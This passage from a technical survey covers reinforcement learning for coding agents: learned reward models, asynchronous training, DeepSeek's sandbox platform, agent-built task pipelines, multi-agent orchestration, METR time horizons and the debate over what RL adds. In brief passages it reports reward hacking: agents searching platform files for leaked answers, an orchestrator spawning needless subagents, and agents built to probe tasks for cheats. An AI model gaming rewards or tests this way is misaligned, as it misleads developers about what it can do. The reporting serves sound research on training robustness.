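Cui and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO. On SWE-bench Verified, the original model scored 53.6%, GRPO raised it to 58.2% and the new method to 63.8%. The GRPO model averaged 114 turns and theirs averaged 82. The extra tests delayed each attempt by only about two seconds, since they mostly ran while the model was writing. One weakness is that the list of relevant files may come from the human fix, so the model is rewarded for looking where the programmer looked. Without that part of the reward, the model still scored 62.0%.

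### Tests that reject good patches

Per-turn rewards based on tests are unreliable when the tests are flawed. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out that tests taken from GitHub are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the reported bug. Time limits can also cause errors. Together AI gave the tests five minutes, compared with 30 in the official SWE-bench evaluation, so a correct patch with slow tests would get no reward.

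Shum and colleagues trained a second model to read a whole session and answer YES or NO to the question of whether the agent had fixed the bug. The score s is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. During RL, the reward is 1 + s for a patch that passes the tests, s for one that fails, and s − 0.5 for an unfinished attempt. A good patch that a faulty test rejects can therefore receive a reward of almost 1, but never more than a patch that passes.

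A model trained with this combination of tests and a learned score reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. With the learned score alone, it improved faster at first but then fell behind, which fits DeepSeek's experience that learned rewards become unreliable in long training.

A scorer can be good at picking the best of several attempts and still work badly for RL. Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers that were about equally good at picking the best attempt. RL went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. To pick a winner, a scorer only has to rank a good attempt first, but RL uses the score of every attempt. The second scorer was badly calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.9 might go with sessions that were right only 60% of the time. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, a model trained with a badly calibrated scorer reached 15%, half the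 result of training with tests alone.

A learned scorer doesn't remove the original problem, however. Shum and colleagues trained theirs on sessions labeled with test results, so it may have learned some of the tests' mistakes. They have to hope that these mistakes differ from task to task and partly cancel out over tens of thousands of sessions.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Golubev and colleagues trained synchronously, waiting for all the attempts in a round to finish before updating the model. This method is simple, and every attempt comes from the latest version of the model. But if 511 attempts finish in five minutes and one takes twenty, most of the GPUs are idle for fifteen minutes.

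Asynchronous training avoids the wait by dividing the GPUs into two groups. One group writes attempts continuously, and the other updates the model whenever enough attempts have finished. In *GLM-5* (2026), the second group sends its new parameters to the first after a fixed number of updates. When new parameters arrive, the system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) pauses the attempts under way, loads the parameters, recomputes the model's stored intermediate results for the text so far, and continues. Within one attempt, one version of the model may therefore diagnose a bug and a later version write the patch.

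The ratio ρ has to correct for this, so the training software needs a record of how probable each token was when the model wrote it. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* stores that probability and the model version with every token, and gives no weight to tokens from versions that are too old. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) drops whole attempts that are too out of date and limits the ratio to 2.

Golubev and colleagues accidentally discovered how much these probabilities matter, even in synchronous training. Partway through a run, they upgraded the program that generated text, and the new version silently excluded unlikely tokens. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.4, the program might now choose it half the time, while the training software still used 0.4. Scores rose at first, fell after five to ten rounds, and recovered once the team turned the exclusion off.

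Generating attempts takes more hardware than training on them. *Arctic-SWE* used eight GPUs, six of them for generation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with up to 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training, which processed more than 80 million attempts in twelve runs. Discarding uninformative groups of attempts, as DAPO does, wastes a lot of computing time when each attempt is slow. *ProRL Agent* (2026) keeps the machines busy by adding new tasks as soon as the queue is empty, without waiting for a batch to finish.

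### Collapse

Training on long episodes sometimes fails abruptly. The reward drops, and the model starts to write fragments or repeat itself. *SimpleTIR* (2025) found that these failures often followed a "void turn", in which the model wrote neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer. Tool output can look unlike anything in the model's earlier training, and the model may respond with an improbable token. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey unrelated to OpenAI's product, explains that the odd response then becomes part of the context and makes the next turn worse. Improbable tokens also cause unusually large updates. *SimpleTIR* excludes any attempt containing a void turn from the update, which also avoids penalizing sensible early turns for the later breakdown.

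*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that training can also collapse when RL reinforces control tokens, the special tokens that structure a tool call, so strongly that the calls stop working. Alternating RL with imitation made training more stable.

Researchers disagree about whether to train on attempts that run out of time, turns or context. Together AI masks them all, so the model doesn't learn from them. Its developers worried that a model might stumble on a working patch, keep changing unrelated files until it hit the limit, and then be rewarded for all of it. In their experiments with a smaller model, masking prevented or delayed collapse. Golubev and colleagues warn against masking, because in their training these attempts were often loops in which the model kept repeating itself. Without a penalty for looping,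 the model may do it more often.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) takes a middle position, masking the tokens of a cut-off attempt but still counting its reward in the group average. *LEGO-RL* (2026) takes another, masking attempts that ended because of an execution failure and keeping those that are valid but incomplete. That distinction makes sense because a loop, unlike a crashed sandbox, is evidence about the model's choices. Giving no reward to unsubmitted patches would seem to address Together AI's concern without discarding attempts that get stuck in loops.

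### Three million sandboxes a day

The DeepSWE developers ran enough containers in parallel to crash Docker, the program that managed them, and had to spread the work over a cluster. DeepSeek's needs are much larger. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that has run all the company's sandboxes for RL and evaluation from DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4.1. One unit of the platform, with about 160 machines, runs around 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has up to 380,000 open at once. A single job may request 32,000.

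Training programs reach all of this through one software kit, `libdsec`, but have to choose a type of sandbox. To check an answer to a contest problem, DSec runs the program in a container that is already waiting, returns the result and cleans up. Nothing carries over to the next check, which is enough for single-step RL on code. For bug fixing, DSec starts a separate container that keeps every edited file, installed package and running service until the session ends. In a sample of containers, half lasted more than 17.4 minutes and one in a hundred lasted over three hours. DSec also offers small virtual machines for uses such as security tasks, and full virtual machines for systems such as Android.

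In an example from Huang and colleagues, starting a container for a bug in a real project takes about a dozen lines of code. The code specifies the image, limits memory and processor cores, and allows downloads from Python's package index but not from JavaScript's. It then runs a command and closes the sandbox.

These containers spend most of their time waiting for the model to write the next command. About 90% use no more than a twentieth of the processor capacity they requested, so one machine can hold more than 3,000. Storage is harder to share. In one week, containers used over 100,000 different workspaces, each with a task's code and its dependencies. Because a session reads only a small part of its image, DSec fetches files only when needed. In a test with 8,192 containers, this cut the time to finish all tasks from more than 60 minutes to about 35.

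In DeepSeek's earlier setup, the harness that passed commands between the model and the sandbox ran inside the GPU training job, and DeepSeek regularly interrupts such jobs to free the GPUs for other work. An interruption stopped the harness but left the sandbox running, with files half edited. To resume, the system had to rebuild the session from a log of commands and their recorded results. It could not rerun the commands, because a command that added a line to a file, for example, would add it twice.

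With V4.1, DeepSeek moved the harness onto DSec. The model still runs on GPUs, but the harness, its tools and the full state of the session are on separate machines. When a training job stops, DSec freezes its sandboxes and frees most of their memory. When the job resumes, it reconnects to them and continues. The separation also improves security because code written by a model runs on a different network from the training servers, and all requests go through one controlled entry point. Some agents had tried to find leaked answers in the platform's files. Huang and colleagues do not measure how much work the move saved.

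Smaller projects have reasons to run sandboxes on the training machines instead. Cui and colleagues ran both sandboxes for each attempt there, using processors and memory that were otherwise largely idle, so they didn't depend on a remote service. Their published timings cover 9,600 attempts in one training run, a load that one unit of DSec handles in less than five minutes on an average day.

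## How did training tasks grow from one answer to hours of work?

The method of training in a sandbox changed little after 2025. Developers put most of their effort into the tasks, which grew from one-line bug fixes to sessions of hundreds of turns. They also increasingly had models write, check and repair those tasks. By November 2026 the best models could finish some well-defined jobs that take a person about a working week, though they were much less reliable at ordinary work inside AI companies.

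### Tasks built by agents

In the early open projects, most tasks began with a bug that somebody had reported, fixed and covered with a test. This limited the number and size of the tasks. Pan and colleagues needed about 200 hours of human work to prepare 2,438 tasks, and the fix in the DeepChem example was a single line.

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes a pipeline that gives most of this work to agents. It starts either from popular public projects on GitHub or from sessions in which DeepSeek's employees and outside partners used a coding agent. From the sessions, DeepSeek keeps the jobs that were very complex or that the model did badly. Then:

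1. One agent checks that the project runs in a container and that a program could verify the work. It picks a starting point, designs several substantial changes to the software, and lists what the tests should establish, including what must still work afterwards.
2. A second agent installs the project in a clean container, adds the tests and the task description, tries everything out, and deletes any traces of the solution.
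3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspecting agent goes through the environment and the attempts. It looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and ways to cheat.
5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent corrects it, makes it harder or easier where necessary, and sends it back for another check.

A hidden test may import a function under a name that the description never mentions, as in the faulty SWE-bench Verified tasks. Golubev and colleagues could only discard such tasks. Here, the inspecting agent can compare the failed attempts with the test, and the repair agent can add the name to the description.

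DeepSeek also trained its model to write better tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness, though it says the model is far from perfect at this. Each time a task is used in a new training run, DeepSeek can check the new attempts for signs of faults in the task. That seems wise, since an agent inspecting a task may well miss the same faults as the agent that wrote it.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, creates training tasks from source code alone, without bug reports, recorded changes, existing tests or documentation. An agent picks a working feature of a program, removes the code behind it, and describes what the feature should do. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature. To write the tests, an agent runs the original code on various inputs and records what happens.

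This could go wrong if the original code has a bug. For example, a test based on the output of the shopping cart's faulty `total` function would fail every correct solution. A later filter should catch this. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a reviewing agent compares its solutions with the description and the test results. If a solution that looks correct fails the tests, or one that looks wrong passes, Ye and colleagues reject the task.

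Ye and colleagues also run each task's tests in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two containers without the feature and pass in the four with the original code. Another agent tries to cheat by searching caches and compiled files for remains of the deleted code. Finally, a strong model attempts each task several times, and they keep only tasks with both successes and failures, which are most likely to be useful for training with GRPO.

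The final set has 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The median solution adds or deletes 142 lines, whereas the human fixes in SWE-bench changed 33 lines on average. About two-thirds of the solutions involve more than one file.

Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with 32 attempts at each task. Large groups of attempts help with hard tasks. At a 5% success rate, the chance that every attempt in a group earns the same reward falls from 66% with eight attempts to 19% with 32, though this requires four times as many attempts.

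The trained model improved on all five outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On ProgramBench, where the model has to write whole programs, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. A model trained on 3,000 filtered tasks did better than one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks in all three comparisons that Ye and colleagues made.

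As training went on, sessions got longer, and the model explored more of the codebase and checked its work in more ways. The reward depended only on the tests, so it didn't directly reward these habits. On 200 tasks kept out of training, most of the improvement occurred by step 40.

### Beyond programming

Developers can let agents break thousands of copies of a software project, but not a company's payroll or its customers' inboxes, so one option is to train agents on imitations of these systems. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI generated synthetic tools and tasks that required them, so that the model could practise with far more tools than its developers could have connected for real.

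For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek used interactions volunteered by employees and partners to build mock versions of common office applications and more specialised business systems. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a mock tool accepts the same input as the real one, returns output in the same structure and enforces the same rules. Employees also sent in cases where the model had failed. The pipeline reconstructs the tools and the conversation from such a case, and the model tries again, this time for a reward. V4.1-Flash scored 54.8% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 37.7% for its predecessor, although the two models differ in much more than this training. Because the mocks are based on recorded interactions, they would lack any rule that never came up in those interactions.

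Web research needs less imitation because a long search can end in a short, easily checked answer. Moonshot trained Kimi-Researcher this way in 2025. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, mostly through RL.

Images widened the range of tasks further. An agent that can process images can inspect a screenshot of the web page it has just built. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot reports RL on counting objects, understanding charts and answering scientific questions that depend on a picture. This training also raised scores on three text-only tests by about two percentage points each. Text-only examples prepared the model for visual tool use better than examples with images did, possibly because Moonshot had few good examples with images.

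Training a model on one kind of task can damage skills it learned from another. According to the *GLM-5* paper, Zhipu AI trained the model with RL on reasoning first, then on agent tasks, then on general ones. To keep it from forgetting the earlier stages, Zhipu used distillation, in which one model learns from another's output probabilities. DeepSeek finished V4.1-Flash with a similar step on a larger scale, using more than 40 teacher models, each the best in some area. At each point in V4.1-Flash's own attempts, the teachers supplied their probabilities for every possible next token. V4.1-Flash learned to match these, so some of what it learned from RL came indirectly, through the teachers.

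### Room for longer sessions

A long session eventually fills the model's context. In 2025, Golubev and colleagues used contexts of up to 131,000 tokens. Zhipu extended GLM-5's limit from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens during mid-training, emphasizing long agent sessions. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens for three-quarters of its pretraining, then on sequences of a million.

Memory was a large part of the difficulty. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context to avoid recomputing them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* puts the main part of this store at 890 bytes per token, or a little under one gigabyte for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token, which would come to about 390 gigabytes for a million. The newer model's computation per new token also grows slowly, rising by about a quarter between a context of 4,000 tokens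 and one of a million. DeepSeek found that raising the context limit to a million tokens during RL kept improving the model's results on extremely long tasks.

A model can also work past its context limit by summarising. When the context is nearly full, the model summarises what it has done and what remains, and the harness starts a new context with that summary in place of the full history. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to do this. WebGPT also worked from summaries in 2021, but a program wrote them by a fixed rule.

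Summaries lose information. In the shopping-cart repair, a model might note that it had corrected the loop but leave out that `invoice.py` still contained the workaround. If the episode continues after the summary and ends in a failed test, RL makes that summary less likely. The model can learn what to record this way, although a single reward for a long episode is a weak signal. OpenAI has not explained how it computed the reward for Codex-Max. Longer contexts haven't made summaries obsolete. DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash on one set of security tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, specifically because Claude Code condenses long sessions.

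With more room, a model may also use more tokens than a task deserves. Golubev and colleagues had a fixed penalty for long sessions. DeepSeek made the penalty depend on a number b between 1 and 100, the reasoning effort, which appears in the prompt. It subtracts from the reward

min(C, k₀ e^(−(b − b₀)/τ) · ℓ/L),

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, b₀ is the lowest effort used in training, C is the largest possible deduction, and k₀ and τ set how heavy the penalty is and how fast it fades. Take invented values of 0.2 for k₀ and 25 for both b₀ and τ. An attempt of the reference length then loses 0.2 at effort 25, 0.07 at effort 50 and only 0.01 at effort 100. The training software compares attempts only with others at the same effort, so the model learns a different trade-off for each setting.

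DeepSeek used this for both single answers and agent sessions. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the score on the DeepSWE benchmark from 66.0% to 74.2% but used about two and a half times as many tokens. Most of that gain came before effort 80. The last step, to 100, made agent sessions 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and improved results very little.

### Several agents at once

An agent that works step by step takes longer as its tasks grow. Moonshot gives the example of its own Kimi K2-Thinking, which can take hundreds of steps in sequence. For *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot trained a model to divide a job among subagents, which are copies of a model that work on different parts at the same time.

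Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, the copy of the model that assigns work to the subagents and combines their results. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their reports like any other output from the environment. This eased the credit assignment problem, since only the orchestrator had to improve. If the subagents were trained too, it would be impossible to tell from a single reward which of ten had made a mistake.

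The reward was

r = λ₁ r₁ + λ₂ r₂ + r₃,

where r₃ scores the result. On r₃ alone, the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself, so r₁ rewards it for starting subagents. That brought its own form of reward hacking, in which the orchestrator started many subagents for no good purpose. The term r₂ therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result counted.

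It also limited the length of an episode in a way that favours parallel work. At each stage it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + the most steps taken by any subagent).

Suppose a job requires reading 60 web pages, at one step per page. A single agent takes 60 steps. If an orchestrator spends one step assigning 40 pages to one subagent and ten each to two others, the job takes 41 critical steps, because only the longest subagent run is added to the orchestrator's step. If it assigns 20 pages to each, the job takes 21. Both splits involve the same total work, which the measure does not count. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel, but many of the tasks were too long to finish within the limit otherwise. On broad web searches, the trained system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and also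 more accurate, scoring 79.0% against 72.8% on a measure that accounts for both missing and mistaken items.

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a lead agent creates teammates that persist through the job, exchange messages, and edit the same copy of the code. The reward combines the result with a bonus for delegating and communicating, minus a penalty for the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps. With eight hours per attempt, teams produced nearly complete solutions to 30.0% of a selection of ProgramBench tasks, compared with 20.4% for single agents. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of larger programming projects, teams averaged 32.9% after 20 hours, compared with 28.2% for single agents.

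Part of this advantage may come from more computation, since teams and single agents had the same number of hours and a team can do more in an hour. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary and compares the best team set-ups it observed with the best single agents. It gives no scores for teams without the special training.

### More than one harness

In 2024, Yang and colleagues raised GPT-4 Turbo's score just by giving it better commands. A model trained in one harness may become good at that harness's commands and do worse with others. This matters commercially because customers choose their own harnesses.

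DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash in several harnesses. Some RL runs mixed different versions of Claude Code, while others mixed OpenCode, Pi and two modes of DeepSeek's own harness. A program running alongside each sandbox translated the sessions into a common format, so the training algorithm could stay the same. Between runs, DeepSeek merged the models that had trained in different harnesses and started the next run from the merged model.

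It then tested the finished model in eight set-ups with the same tasks.

| Harness | DeepSWE benchmark | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex (OpenAI's harness) | 65.6% | 84.1% |
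| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

DeepSeek doesn't list mini-SWE or Codex among the harnesses it used in training. Yet the model got its best DeepSWE result in one of them, and in the other it did about as well as in OpenCode, which it had trained on. The skill evidently carries over to other harnesses, but we can't tell how much training in several harnesses contributed, because DeepSeek shows no comparable model trained in only one.

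The choice of harness still changes the DeepSWE score by almost nine points. In DeepSeek's comparison with other companies' models, V4.1-Flash leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.2 points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 6.7. The comparison uses V4.1-Flash's score from mini-SWE, which DeepSeek says it chose to match the benchmark's official set-up.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written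 as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. With a horizon of 12 hours and an invented β of 0.8, the chance reaches 80% only for tasks of about 2.1 hours or less.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

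The length of the tasks that models could finish, called their time horizon, rose quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had predicted a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026. METR published an updated measure in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

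Individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to separate the best models. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

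ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem with the curve itself. For models, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

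A more serious limitation is that METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Developers use similar tasks for RL, so METR's tasks may show models at their best. METR says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included work that calls for more judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI models. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

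Companies' records of their own work also give lower figures. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company reported that agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. Results varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models.

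*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal data with METR's measure at 80% reliability. For the same models, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For September's best models, Naam put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours and calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. This is compatible with the 46% success rate on much longer tasks if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, because an agent could then complete nearly half of the three-hour tasks and still fail more than a fifth of the 15-minute ones. However, Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from another index of benchmark scores, and acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

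The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

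## How much of the change was due to reinforcement learning?

In the cleanest open experiments, by Golubev and colleagues and by the DeepSWE developers, RL accounts for a little under half of the final score on SWE-bench Verified. But both runs started from models that Alibaba had already trained heavily. The agents of 2026 also had better base models, more recorded sessions to imitate and better harnesses than were available in 2021, and any of these might explain some of the improvement usually credited to RL. Nobody has separated all these effects in one experiment, though several studies hold some of the factors fixed and vary the others.

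### Practice on single steps

In September 2025 a team at Moonshot AI published an unusually detailed breakdown of one coding agent's training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, first trained a model with 72 billion parameters on the separate steps of a workflow like Agentless, then measured how easily it could become an agent. They began with the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and added three stages:

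1. In mid-training, the model read about 150 billion tokens, drawn largely from GitHub issues and code changes.
2. In fine-tuning, it imitated DeepSeek-R1 finding the right files and writing patches and tests.
3. In single-step RL, it received the contents of the relevant files and wrote either a patch or a test. A patch earned 1 if the project's tests passed. A test earned 1 if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

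The model fixed 60.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified when used in a workflow with 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue, the best workflow result at the time. It fixed 48.0% with one patch and one test for each issue.

The team then fine-tuned it on 5,016 agent sessions that others had recorded with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used no multi-turn RL. The resulting agent, run in the SWE-agent harness with up to 100 turns, fixed 48.6% of the bugs in a single attempt, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (49%).

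To find out what the workflow training contributed, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the model on the same agent sessions: the base model and the version from each of the three stages. The base model needed all 5,016 sessions (about 403 million tokens) to reach its best single-attempt score. The version from the RL stage matched that score with 100 sessions (about 8.4 million tokens), 48 times fewer tokens.

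The whole factor of 48 can't be attributed to RL, because it compares a model with none of the extra training to a model with all of it. The version with only mid-training performed about as well as the later ones once it had 200 agent sessions to learn from. The RL version was still the best in nearly every comparison, but the differences between versions were much smaller after mid-training.

The saving also looks larger than it was because the model had clearly trained on some agent sessions during mid-training, before the count began. The mid-training data included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text with examples of reasoning and agent interaction, which the team repeated four times, for a total of about 80 of the 150 billion tokens. The paper's main text doesn't break this down into reasoning and agent sessions.

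Before training on any agent sessions, the RL version did worse as an agent than the version before it, which had only imitated R1. Yang and colleagues suggest that RL had fitted the model too closely to the workflow's input and output formats. In this experiment, then, single-step RL made the model quicker to train into an agent but did not directly make it a better one.

The RL version also made better use of long sessions. After fine-tuning all four versions on the full set of sessions, the team varied the number of turns allowed and counted a bug as fixed if any of three attempts succeeded. The base model gained little after about 50 turns, the mid-trained version after 60 and the version that had imitated R1 after 70. The RL version was still improving beyond 70. The team hypothesizes that a model that has learned to re-examine its reasoning will also re-examine its work over many turns.

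A second measurement gives this hypothesis only modest support. The team had another model mark the point in each session at which the agent had finished its first fix but not yet rerun the tests. Over three runs of the benchmark, the agent built on the base model would have succeeded 484 times if it had submitted at that point, and it succeeded another 94 times by continuing. For the agent built on the RL version, the figures were 605 and 113. Of the RL version's 140 extra successes, 121 came from the first fix. The workflow training mostly added skill at writing patches, which the single-step RL had rewarded.

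### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes, the base model sets the limit on what an agent can do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) argued for roughly this view and started a dispute that was still going on in late 2026.

Their argument relies on the difference between pass@1 and pass@k for a large k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. In a hypothetical example, a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1% before RL. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

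| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

By pass@1 the model is 15 times better. By pass@256 it has lost almost half of what it could do.

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involved images. The RL-trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. During another training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256.

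A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, since a program has to pass every test. The researchers also found that base models assigned high probabilities to the solutions that RL-trained models wrote, which suggests that RL selected from solutions the base models could already produce, but they checked this on only two problems.

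A small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Unlike RL, copying a stronger model adds abilities by this measure.

A later experiment suggests that RL may need to change only a small share of a model's token choices. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with 4 billion parameters, which solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems in one attempt, with an RL-trained version, which solved 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but inserted the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain.

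The 4% figure can make the RL model's contribution look smaller than it was. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the RL model supplied about 250 tokens per answer, each of which influenced the text after it. The answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not produce the same benefit. RL evidently taught the model when to change course, even if the base model could write everything in between.

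There is good reason to expect a limit of this kind, because a model that never solves a problem gets no information from attempting it, as in the groups of eight patches. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that would require new ways of reasoning, and proposes a curriculum to get past the limit. Kimi-Dev's training included a simple curriculum, which set aside problems the model had failed 16 times out of 16 and brought them back once the model had improved on easier ones. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (April 2026) still described the limits of base models as "largely unbreached".

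By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create abilities by improving the simple steps from which a model builds a complex solution. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the task in about 4% of attempts. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but it couldn't complete the whole task in any practical number of attempts. Since agents work in long sequences of steps, the difference between doing a step sometimes and doing it reliably matters more for them than for a model that answers a single question.

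Yue and colleagues had named the lack of multi-turn interaction as a possible cause of their result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small set of paragraphs. They trained one copy by RL and another by imitation on the same 200 questions, then counted how many test questions each answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

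| Questions (100 of each) | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

An example of the last kind is a question about the nationality of a film's director, where the model must identify the director before looking up the nationality. On such questions, the RL model's lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics.

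The effect is small. The RL model gained five questions of the last kind and lost one. If each of those six changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger, because only the RL model could solve nine of the questions and only the imitator could solve one. But the imitator learned from sessions that the researchers assembled from the dataset's annotations, and it might have learned more from recordings of a strong agent.

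The dispute matters less for autonomy than it seems to. Somebody who leaves an agent running overnight gets one attempt, not 256, and often has no tests that could pick out the best of 256. Many actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't be tried 256 times. A model that fixes a bug in one attempt out of a hundred is no use as an unattended agent, even if its pass@256 is high. So even if RL only made existing abilities reliable, it could still have been what made these models usable without supervision.

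### Training in the wrong pipeline

That reliability may not carry over to a different environment. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) at LinkedIn trained Qwen3-32B to repair code changes that had failed to build. They had about 1,000 real cases and two versions of the repair pipeline. The full version resembled the one LinkedIn used in practice. After a failed repair, it could look up another suggested fix and try again, and a language model checked that no repair had reduced test coverage. RL in the full version would have taken too much computing, so the team built a simplified one with a single suggested fix, shorter episodes and no coverage check. The model had the same tools in both.

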